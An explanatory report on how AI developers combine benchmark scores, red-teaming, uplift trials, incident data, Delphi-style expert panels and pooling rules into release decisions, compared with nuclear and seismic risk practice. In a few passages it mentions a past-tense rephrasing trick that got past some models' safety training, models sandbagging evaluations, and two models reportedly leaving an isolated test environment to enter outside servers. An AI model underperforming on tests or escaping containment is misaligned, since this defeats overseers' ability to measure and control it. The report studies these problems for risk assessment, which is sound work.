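# Combining evaluations, expert judgement and forecasts into decisions about AI model risk

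## What counts as evidence about a model's risk, and why it is hard to add up

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI model may do and how likely that harm is. Companies that build the most capable models do this when deciding whether to train a model further, release it, release it with restrictions or hold it back. A few governments have begun to write parts of the process into law.

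A decision about a model's risk has to be something close to a yes or a no, but the evidence is usually mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, describes a typical case. In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models could help people make biological weapons. The tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help, and the companies released them with additional safeguards. The results did not establish that the models were either dangerous or safe, so somebody had to judge how much weight to give them.

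### Risk and capability

Risk here means the probability of a stated harm in a stated period, and the size of that harm. A capability is something a model can do under given conditions, such as finding a flaw in a program. Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from having access to a model. A capability is a source of risk, but many other factors affect whether it leads to harm.

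*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford, illustrates the path from model to harm with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. A moderately skilled gang uses a model to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages to small firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that such gangs make 200 attempts a year and 2% succeed, giving four successful attacks. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, there are six. If it also makes attacks so cheap that the number of attempts doubles, there are twelve. The model and its test scores are the same in the last two cases, but the harm doubles because the gangs attack more often.

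Other industries set their limits in terms of risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Each of these limits is a threshold, meaning a level set in advance that triggers a stated action. AI developers mostly base their thresholds on capabilities instead. They attach these thresholds to if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security if a model proves able to help novices build a chemical weapon.

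The substitution is practical because a developer can test a capability before release, whereas the number of attackers and their success rate can be observed only afterwards, if at all. But Ziosi and colleagues argue that a capability threshold captures mainly the possibility of harm. It omits conditions such as who the attackers are and how well their targets defend themselves, and without those it is hard to justify any particular level of safeguard.

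### What tests of the model can show

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures how often a model completes those tasks, which makes models easy to compare until the best ones all score near the maximum. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. This is evidence that the agent can find flaws, but the score doesn't measure who would use it, against which systems, or whether the owners would repair the flaws first.

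Red-teaming replaces the fixed list with people or automated systems that act as adversaries and adapt their attacks to the model. The attacks can be as simple as rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, which researchers used to get past some models' safety training. Red-teaming measures what a particular team could find with its instructions, tools and number of attempts. Faults may remain even if the team finds nothing, and Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an empty result as a sign of low risk.

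Both methods suffer from what the same authors call the evaluation gap, the distance between a model's performance in tests before release and its behaviour in the world. They trace it to three weaknesses:

- Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models can also perform below their real ability during a test, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging.
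- A sound score may not carry over to use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.
- Nobody can list in advance all the uses to which people will put a general-purpose model, so no set of tests covers every way of failing.

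Test scores can be too high or too low. Shortcuts inflate them, as do test tasks that are tidier than real work. Sandbagging lowers them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may also lower scores by giving a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. A regulator therefore cannot correct the results by adding or subtracting the same amount from each one.

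### What people and events can show

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps its users. Organisers give one group access to the model, withhold it from a comparable group, and measure the difference in success. A recent randomised trial did this with novices in a biology laboratory, using models from mid-2025. Of all the kinds of test, this comes closest to measuring what a risk estimate needs, but it leaves out how many people would try to do harm and what else might stop them. Realistic trials are also expensive, and slow enough that developers may be selling a stronger model by the time the results are ready. The participants are volunteers working on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

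Incidents and monitoring supply evidence from outside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). An event like this shows that something can happen, but not how often. Estimating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which the same thing could have happened, and companies disclose little of the usage data needed to count them. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so a rise in their counts may reflect more harm or only more reporting.

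Expert judgement fills gaps in measurement with what informed people believe. Bengio and colleagues' contributors, for example, largely agreed on the core findings but differed on how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will prove adequate, and a release decision depends on both. Expert elicitation, a planned procedure for collecting numerical judgements and their uncertainty, makes such differences explicit. The Delphi method, for instance, collects anonymous estimates over several rounds. The result still depends on whom the organisers invite. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Infobae, 56% of AI experts expected the technology to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

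A forecast is a judgement that gives a probability for a defined outcome by a given date, so events can prove it right or wrong. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of AI capabilities that they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict. A forecast is useful because it condenses everything its author knows into one number, but a reader cannot tell from that number which evidence went into it.

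### Scoring a probability

Forecasts have an advantage over other opinions because they can be scored against what happens. One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

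The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For N questions with yes-or-no outcomes it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 90% forecast costs 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, so confident errors are expensive. The rule also encourages honesty: if a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q.

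The Brier score is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5% a year, and one forecaster says 5% every year while another says 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60%. If that happens, the forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, which is better than the 0.0025 of the forecaster who was right. As long as nothing happens, the lowest forecast gets the best score. A record on frequent, short-term questions can show that a person is careful with probabilities in general, but applying it to AI catastrophes assumes that the skill transfers.

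### Combining findings

In principle there is a correct way to put unlike pieces of evidence together. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability one gave to a hypothesis before seeing the new evidence, and revises it by a likelihood ratio: how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In terms of odds (a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99), the rule is a multiplication:

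odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

For example, assessors might give a prior of 1% to the hypothesis that releasing a certain model would lead to a specified serious harm within a year. The model then does unexpectedly well on a benchmark, and the assessors think this result is five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Next, a red team reports that the model's advice is usable, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 15 to 99, a probability of about 13%.

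This calculation holds only if the two findings are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true would learn nothing about the red team's report from seeing the benchmark score. If the red team took its questions from the benchmark, its report would repeat the first finding whether or not the hypothesis was true. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at about 5%. If the overlap were partial and the ratio were 1.5, the probability would be about 7%. A developer whose rule was to hold back any model above 10% would withhold this one if the findings were independent, but release it in the other two cases. Multiplying 5 by 3 counts any shared evidence twice, so the exact rule uses the probability of the red team's report *given the benchmark score*, under the hypothesis and under its opposite.

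Dependence of this kind is common in AI. A developer's tests may all use the same weak tools. Experts on a panel have often read the same published test results, and forecasters have read the experts' views. Dependence affects reassuring findings just as much. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time and a harmless one passes 95% of the time. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 1%, a pass lowers it to about 0.2%. If sandbagging lets the dangerous model pass 60% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 0.6%. A second test with the same flaw may add next to nothing, so five passed tests can be worth little more than one.

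The likelihood ratios of 5 and 3 above are judgements. Nobody has a large sample of models whose danger is known, so no table lists how much more often dangerous models score well on a given benchmark than safe ones. Bayes' rule keeps the arithmetic consistent and shows which judgements matter most, but somebody still has to make them.

### The state of risk estimation

Ziosi and colleagues find that risk estimation for AI is well behind risk estimation in other fields. Nuclear engineers use branching diagrams to trace an accident back to its causes and forward to its consequences. An equivalent for AI would have to include capability evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to combine these sources systematically as an unsolved problem. They think expert elicitation may be necessary where historical data are sparse, but its proper use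 and limits for AI remain little explored.

Numerical estimates make risks easier to compare and add together, but they can obscure uncertainty and suggest a precision that nobody has. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to capture in a single clear measure, and others involve many interacting scenarios. A model also poses several risks at once, so someone must decide how to weigh a small chance of mass casualties against a near-certain rise in fraud, or whether one unacceptable risk is enough to make the whole model unacceptable. Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave these judgements implicit.

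The choice of baseline can also hide growing risk. Many companies estimate marginal risk, the amount a model adds to existing risk, and some measure it against their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release in a series added 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase would look modest, but the total risk would more than double after eight releases.

These objections apply more to careless numerical estimates than to numerical estimates in general. A committee that refuses to estimate a probability still assumes one when it releases a model, but outsiders can't examine it. Outsiders already have little to examine. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

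The use of panels and forecasts in such decisions therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a structured procedure for collecting and combining judgements produces better estimates than the same experts would give without it. The second is whether anyone outside a company can check that it did what it promised when it trains, releases or withholds a model based on such an estimate.

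## The Delphi method at RAND and the experiments that tested it

The Delphi method grew out of American military planning in the early 1950s. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. They wanted to know how well groups of experts could predict. RAND's Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer tried the method on a question no experiment could settle: how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type would the Soviet Union need to cripple the United States?

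### The first panel

Dalkey and Helmer questioned seven experts anonymously: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. RAND kept the study secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer published an account of it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

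Nobody could tell whether the right number lay between 167 and 360, because the panel's estimates would also have narrowed if its members had drifted into a shared mistake. To find out whether the method improves estimates, researchers had to test it on questions with known answers.

### What each step is for

In a typical Delphi exercise, a facilitator sends panellists a questionnaire, which they answer privately. The facilitator then sends back a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). In the classical version, panellists whose answers fall in those quarters may have to give their reasons. Everyone then answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing.

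The method has four defining features, and each targets a weakness of ordinary meetings:

- Anonymity limits the influence of rank and of forceful speakers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, observed that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know.
- Iteration, the repetition of the questions, lets panellists change their minds without losing face.
- Controlled feedback cuts out what Dalkey called noise, the part of a discussion that serves personal or group interests instead of the problem. It also passes on the views of quiet members.
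- Statistical pooling removes the need to agree. The group's answer is the mean or median of the last round, so a dissenter can hold out and still count.

Pooling is useful even without the other features. Dalkey pointed out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further away, and if it lies below, everyone who answered above is further away. So someone who cannot tell which expert is best will, more often than not, do at least as well by taking the median as by picking one expert at random.

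### The experimental record

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues ran ten experiments with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 members, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

Six years later RAND published a much harsher assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and concluded that the method was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. He found that organisers chose "experts" by no consistent rule, asked vague questions and seldom compared the answers with anything outside the panel. He recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

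Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, later counted the experiments that had compared Delphi with the alternatives. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Their summary gives one tie for this comparison, although the studies they describe include two ties and one split result. Compared with the average judgement of people who had not interacted, Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties.

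The second score makes Delphi look better than the evidence supports. Only five of the twelve studies that favoured it found a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and two of those five may use the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. The remaining two favoured it only under some conditions. In one of these, by Parenté and colleagues, accuracy rose over the rounds when panellists predicted *when* an event would happen, but not when they predicted *if* it would. Estimating the risk from an AI model is mostly a matter of predicting if an event will happen.

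The tasks were also very different from risk assessment. Most panellists were students, and panels typically estimated facts such as the diameter of Jupiter or predicted the margin of victory in a college football game. In Brockhoff's study, the one with the split result, Delphi did better than discussion on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. Rowe and Wright note that these simplified versions may also understate how well the method works, because they left out real experts and the exchange of reasons. But the discussion groups were equally artificial. Colleagues who know each other's strengths and care about the result might do better than strangers in a laboratory.

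### Why agreement is not accuracy

Panels generally converge from one round to the next, whether or not they are learning anything. A panellist who sees that most others gave a lower number has a social reason to lower their own, even if nobody has offered an argument. Sackman called the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Rowe and Wright tested this by giving some panellists only averages, others only reasons, and a third group no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the rest, but their changes tended to improve accuracy, while the larger changes in the other two groups did not.

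Convergence helps if the panellists who know least change their estimates most, since the middle estimate then moves towards the estimates of those who know more. Rowe and Wright found this pattern in their data. But convergence can only help in this way if some panellists know more than others. Jolson and Rossow asked staff of a computing company and naval personnel to estimate almanac values. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In an experiment by Sniezek, Delphi did no better than simple averaging because all the panellists had the same information. AI panels have a similar limitation because their members often share sources.

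Dalkey found that the average error in the first round rose with the spread of the answers, so wide disagreement was a reasonable sign that the group might be far off. Later rounds shrink the spread, so a decision-maker who sees only the final range loses much of that information. This is a good reason to publish both the first-round and final ranges.

### What experts can be expert about

Major industrial accidents, like AI catastrophes, are too rare for anyone to check estimates of their risk. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that experts plausibly deserve special trust in such cases, but only about well-understood, local causal mechanisms.

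They reach it by considering what an expert might have that other people lack. One possibility is knowledge of past cases, but this gives only a small advantage even in good conditions. Insurance underwriters, who regularly see mortality data at work, judged mortality risks only slightly better than lay people did. For rare accidents, there are too few past cases to learn from. Experts also don't find out whether their earlier estimates were right, so they don't improve with practice.

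General forecasting skill is another candidate. Tournaments have identified superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on questions about politics and the news. Rae and Alexander think that superforecasters may simply know a lot about current affairs. No record of forecasts about rare disasters is long enough to show who is good at making them.

The remaining advantage is an understanding of causes. An engineer can calculate how a loaded structure will behave because a few physical laws govern it. This understanding helps less as more of the outcome depends on factors the causal model leaves out. For example, it helps more in predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature than in predicting how governments will respond.

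By this standard, a virologist may be well placed to judge whether a model's laboratory advice contains an error that would ruin an experiment, but has no comparable basis for estimating how likely it is that some group will attempt an attack within a year. Splitting the problem lets each specialist answer the part they understand, but Rae and Alexander find mixed evidence that it improves forecasts. The split may be wrong, and experts may misunderstand which part they are estimating.

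Rae and Alexander's case rests on a lack of evidence. It undermines the claim that an elaborate procedure makes expert estimates of rare risks objective, but it does not show that those estimates are worse than whatever a decision-maker would use instead. They would rather have experts describe the sources of risk, the safety measures and the quality of the evidence than serve as what they call "truth-engines". Those descriptions are useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but the company cannot use them to determine whether a numerical threshold has been crossed.

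### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that keeps the exchange of reasons and drops the pursuit of agreement. Its name lists its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and the background material, then gives a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names. The experts compare evidence and reasons, and check that they have understood the question in the same way.
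3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private, and is free to leave the first answer unchanged.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. They may count all experts equally or give more weight to those who did well on test questions.

For a quantity, the protocol asks four things in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Suppose an expert is estimating the number of serious ransomware attacks on a country's hospitals next year, and answers 100, 400, 200 and 60%. A colleague may have given an 80% range, so the organisers first stretch or shrink every range to a common level. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value H, stated confidence C and target confidence S:

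new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C

new highest = B + (H − B) × S/C

At a target of 80%, this expert's range becomes roughly 67 to 467. The adjustment is crude because it assumes that the range grows in proportion to confidence, but it makes the answers comparable. For questions about the probability of a single event, organisers usually leave out the fourth part, because confidence in a probability is hard to interpret and even harder to score.

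Research supports some of the steps better than others. Rae and Alexander recommend asking for limits before a best estimate because this counters anchoring, the tendency to settle on a number and then adjust it too little. The discussion can reveal that people who agree an event has "medium likelihood" have very different probabilities in mind. Rowe and Wright's experiment supports sharing reasons, though its panellists exchanged them in writing.

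The support for live discussion is weaker. An older procedure, the Nominal Group Technique, also has experts talk between two private estimates. Among the studies Rowe and Wright review that compare it with Delphi, some found it more accurate, three found no notable difference and one found it worse. Discussion lets experts explain themselves, but it also means fluent speakers can dominate, which anonymity was supposed to limit. A facilitator therefore has to draw out minority views, and the private second estimate lets experts disagree with whoever dominated the conversation.

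### Turning several estimates into one

Both procedures end with a pooling rule, the formula that turns many estimates into one. Three rules are common. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the mean is

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle value once the estimates are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

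O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a specified catastrophe within a year. They answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The developer has promised to hold the model back if the probability exceeds 1%. The table shows the pooled result and how it would change if one expert had answered differently.

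| Pooling rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 3%, not 10% | Lowest answer is 0.0001%, not 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.28% | 0.88% | 2.28% |
| Median | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.25% | 0.13% |

With the original answers, the developer holds the model back if it uses the mean and releases it if it uses either of the other rules, even though the experts and their evidence are the same.

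The argument for using the mean is that we don't know which expert is right. If each is equally likely to have the correct probability, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean of their five answers, or 2.28%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the pessimist is right, which someone trying to limit expected harm should not ignore. The mean also has the best record on ordinary questions. Rae and Alexander cite Clemen, who reviewed twenty years of research and found that an equally weighted average was often the best way to combine forecasts, and they found no evidence that more complicated methods do better.

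Part of the reason is mathematical, since the error of the mean can never exceed the average error of the individuals. This guarantee helps little with rare events. If the true probability in the example were 0.3%, the mean would be off by about 1.98 percentage points and the average expert by about 2.18. But the mean would still be more than seven times too high, and four of the five experts would be closer to the truth. Because probabilities cannot fall below zero, one expert's overestimate of a rare event can raise the mean far more than any underestimate can lower it.

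The median avoids this problem because a panellist who misreads the question or exaggerates to force a decision cannot move it far. Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean that excludes extreme values, when outliers would distort the result. But the median ignores how strongly a minority disagrees. If the two most worried experts had both said 50%, the median would still be 0.3%. This is a serious drawback if those two understand a route to disaster that the others have missed.

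The geometric mean of odds treats disagreements as ratios, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as going from 1% to 10%. This suits rare events, on which experts often differ by factors of ten. It also fits Bayes' rule, because if a new test result makes every expert multiply their odds by five, the pooled odds are multiplied by five too. Taking the mean of the probabilities doesn't generally have this property. However, an overconfident optimist can drag the geometric mean down, as the last column of the table shows, and a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other experts answer.

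Baron and colleagues, whom Rae and Alexander cite, found that pushing averaged probabilities towards 0% or 100% makes them more accurate. Random error can raise a very low estimate further than it can lower it, so the average ends up too close to 50%. This suggests that the plain mean overstates rare risks. But researchers can measure such a correction only on events that happen often enough to score.

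The choice between the mean and the median therefore depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A developer has a reason to prefer the mean if it considers a wrongful release much worse than a needless delay, and the median if it worries that a single alarmist will skew the result. In either case, it has to commit to a pooling rule before it sees the estimates. If it sets only a 1% threshold in advance, it can still choose the outcome afterwards by choosing the rule.

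## Expert judgement in nuclear reactor safety

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have had to estimate the probability of rare disasters. They break an accident into steps, measure the steps they can and ask experts about the rest. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has detailed guidance on how to consult those experts. Much of it goes back to two large studies of the same earthquake hazard that reached different answers.

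### How the risk calculation works

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often an accident will happen by tracing the ways it could unfold. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts with an initiating event and splits at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Analysts calculate the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along it.

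In this invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years on average. Its emergency generators fail to start 1% of the time. If they fail, operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the reactor core overheats. If the core is damaged, there is a 10% chance that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, will leak.

| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
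|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| Generators fail, operators restore power | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Core damage, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.000045 |
| Core damage, containment leaks | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.000005 |

The last path happens about once in 200,000 years. Nobody can measure that frequency directly, but engineers can count power cuts and run thousands of generator tests.

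Analysts have to estimate each probability assuming that everything earlier on the path has already happened. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. If every power cut in the example came with a flood that stopped the generators half the time, the frequency of a leak would be 50 times higher.

### From the Rasmussen study to NUREG-1150

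The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first to apply this method to whole nuclear power plants. It estimated that the risk of a serious accident was very low and gave a margin of error. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but judged that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, because some of the data were thin and the analysts had no good way to estimate the chance of multiple failures from a common cause. The group could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, two months before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

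Analysts can easily understate uncertainty when they multiply probabilities. Suppose each of the three failure probabilities in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about seven. But if the analysts were too optimistic about all three for the same reason, the true frequency could be 27 times their estimate.

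The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, made expert judgement a formal part of the calculation. Many of the events it covered were too rare or too violent for experiments to give definite answers. For these, according to *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on the study's method, specialists who had studied the physics were the best source available. The organisers chose experts with diverse views, trained them to give probabilities and watch for common biases, documented their reasoning, and weighted them equally.

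A review for the NRC of other projects that had used expert opinion suggests why the training was needed. Most had made little use of elicitation specialists and had relied on the experts' common sense. According to the NRC's record of NUREG-1150's work on core damage, however, the project staff acted as their own panel on some important issues instead of using an outside one.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

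Earthquakes are hard to handle in an event tree because a single one can disable several barriers at once. Large earthquakes are also rare in the eastern United States, and their causes there are poorly understood. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, estimated the earthquake hazard at all 69 sites with operating nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did the same for most of those sites.

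The Livermore and EPRI studies both produced hazard curves, which show the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Livermore questioned its experts individually about where earthquakes start and how strongly the ground would shake. EPRI put its experts on earthquake sources into teams, while its own analysts combined several models of the shaking. At most sites the mean curves from the two studies differed significantly, but the medians were much closer.

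Extreme answers can produce this pattern. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of destructive shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times the other four experts' estimate. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that in some studies outliers had swamped the other experts' estimates in this way. In one study, an expert gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale across a whole region of the country.

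Budnitz and his six co-authors were the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up because nobody could fully explain the gap between the two studies. The committee reviewed past practice more broadly instead of looking for the errors in either study, and concluded that hazard studies disagree mainly because of how they are run, not because of the earth science. It reached this conclusion by informed judgement, without a controlled experiment.

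### The SSHAC process

The committee's procedure, now called the SSHAC process, doesn't require experts to agree about the science. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things a panel might agree on: a single value or model, a probability distribution, a distribution representing the panel's combined views, or one representing the views of the whole informed scientific community. They aim for the last because it is the easiest to reach and, they argue, the most useful for public policy. At their trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking they would use, but gave very similar answers when they could spread weights across all the models.

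These weights go into a logic tree. It looks like an event tree, but its branches are competing descriptions of the world, such as two models of how shaking fades with distance. The current guidance, NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), assigns the work of building the tree to people in separate roles:

- Proponents argue for particular models and defend them against challenges.
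- Resource experts present data, with its limitations, and do not promote any model.
- The technical integration team evaluates what it has heard, builds the logic tree and takes responsibility for it.
- Peer reviewers check the team's work but do not contribute to it.

People may change roles if everyone present knows. The NRC reports that experts who temporarily acted as proponents have openly described the weaknesses of their own models and sometimes recommended against using those models.

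Studies can follow the process at four levels of effort:

| Level | Who builds the model | How outside experts contribute | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Through their published work | At least two |
| 2 | One or more small teams | Through direct contact with the team | Two or more, who also comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | A team of five or more | By presenting and debating at workshops | Ideally five, who also question the team at a workshop |
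| 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own model, and a facilitator who combines them | As at Level 3 | As at Level 3 |

The largest increase in cost and time comes between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring.

Peer review is participatory, meaning that reviewers follow the study from its plan onwards, because a serious omission found only at the end might force the team to repeat almost everything. The reviewers decide whether the team considered the full range of views and gave adequate reasons for its choices, but they do not have to agree with the final model. They report their verdict in a closure letter.

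### Weighting without a vote

The committee found it hardest to decide how to treat an outlier who cannot support an extreme answer but will not change it. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how common the view is among specialists. If the outlier concedes that only one specialist in 100 would share it, the view gets a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. In the earlier example, this lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

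This fits the aim of representing the scientific community, but it comes close to a vote, so an expert who was alone in being right would have almost no effect on the result. The committee did allow the facilitator to depart from a simple average. If two experts disagree because of one piece of evidence, for example, the facilitator may judge where that evidence applies and draw the combined curve accordingly.

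The 2018 guidance relies more on argument. The integration team must justify the weight it gives each model and its decision to leave others out. It may not give a token weight to a model it considers indefensible just to appear inclusive. This makes the judgement easier to inspect but gives the team more power, so the result depends on whether reviewers are willing to challenge the team. Scientists at the Montserrat volcano used another approach, weighting experts by their performance on test questions.

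The guidance also tries to stop experts from working towards a convenient answer. If they know how much shaking a plant's design can withstand, they may drift towards a hazard estimate just below it. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only relative to a base case, so that experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing whether the plant would pass. An AI developer could likewise ask a panel about each step of a risk model without showing how close the total risk estimate was to the threshold for holding back the AI model.

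### How the results enter NRC decisions

Federal regulations require an appropriate analysis of the uncertainty in the earthquake that a plant must be able to withstand, according to earlier guidance from the NRC. The SSHAC guidelines describe an acceptable way to do this, but they are not legally binding. To count as a SSHAC study at any level, a project must have five features:

1. clearly defined roles
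2. an objective evaluation of all relevant data, models and methods
3. a model that expresses both the best estimate and the uncertainty around it
4. documentation detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation
5. independent participatory peer review.

The organisation that needs the study, usually the plant's owner, pays for it. Once work starts, that organisation may change the schedule or the required outputs but should not otherwise intervene. NRC staff can observe the workshops and comment at the end of each day. After the reviewers issue their closure letter, the NRC can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. According to its guidance, the NRC is highly unlikely to reject a properly conducted study. An accepted study helps determine how much shaking the plant's design must allow for. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC required the owners of every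 operating US commercial reactor to provide new information, and the owners reassessed their earthquake hazard with Level 3 studies.

The NRC also uses expert judgement in more routine decisions, such as assessing the risk from a fault or error at a plant. Its staff sometimes lack the operating data to estimate how likely a component was to fail. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* set out a formal method to replace the informal consultations staff had relied on in these cases.

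There is less evidence that the SSHAC process makes hazard estimates more accurate. The National Academies reviewed the 1997 report and called its contributions substantial, but they assessed the method rather than the accuracy of its estimates. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, so it relies on the team's adherence to the process and the reviewers' endorsement. SSHAC itself aimed for results that would remain stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. Stability helps plant designers, but an estimate can also be stable because the whole field shares the same mistake.

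### The conditions AI lacks

The NRC's approach depends partly on physics. Experts disagree about how shaking fades with distance, but physical laws and earthquake recordings limit how much they can reasonably disagree. Estimates of harm from AI misuse are less constrained because attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest defence and change their methods when one fails.

AI developers can collect component data by running a model on the same task thousands of times, much as engineers test a generator. This lets them measure some of the early steps from capability to harm. They have far less evidence about how many people will attempt an attack or how often defenders will stop them. Analysts modelling the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks have used expert panels to estimate such quantities, but those panels have nothing like the nuclear industry's operating records to draw on.

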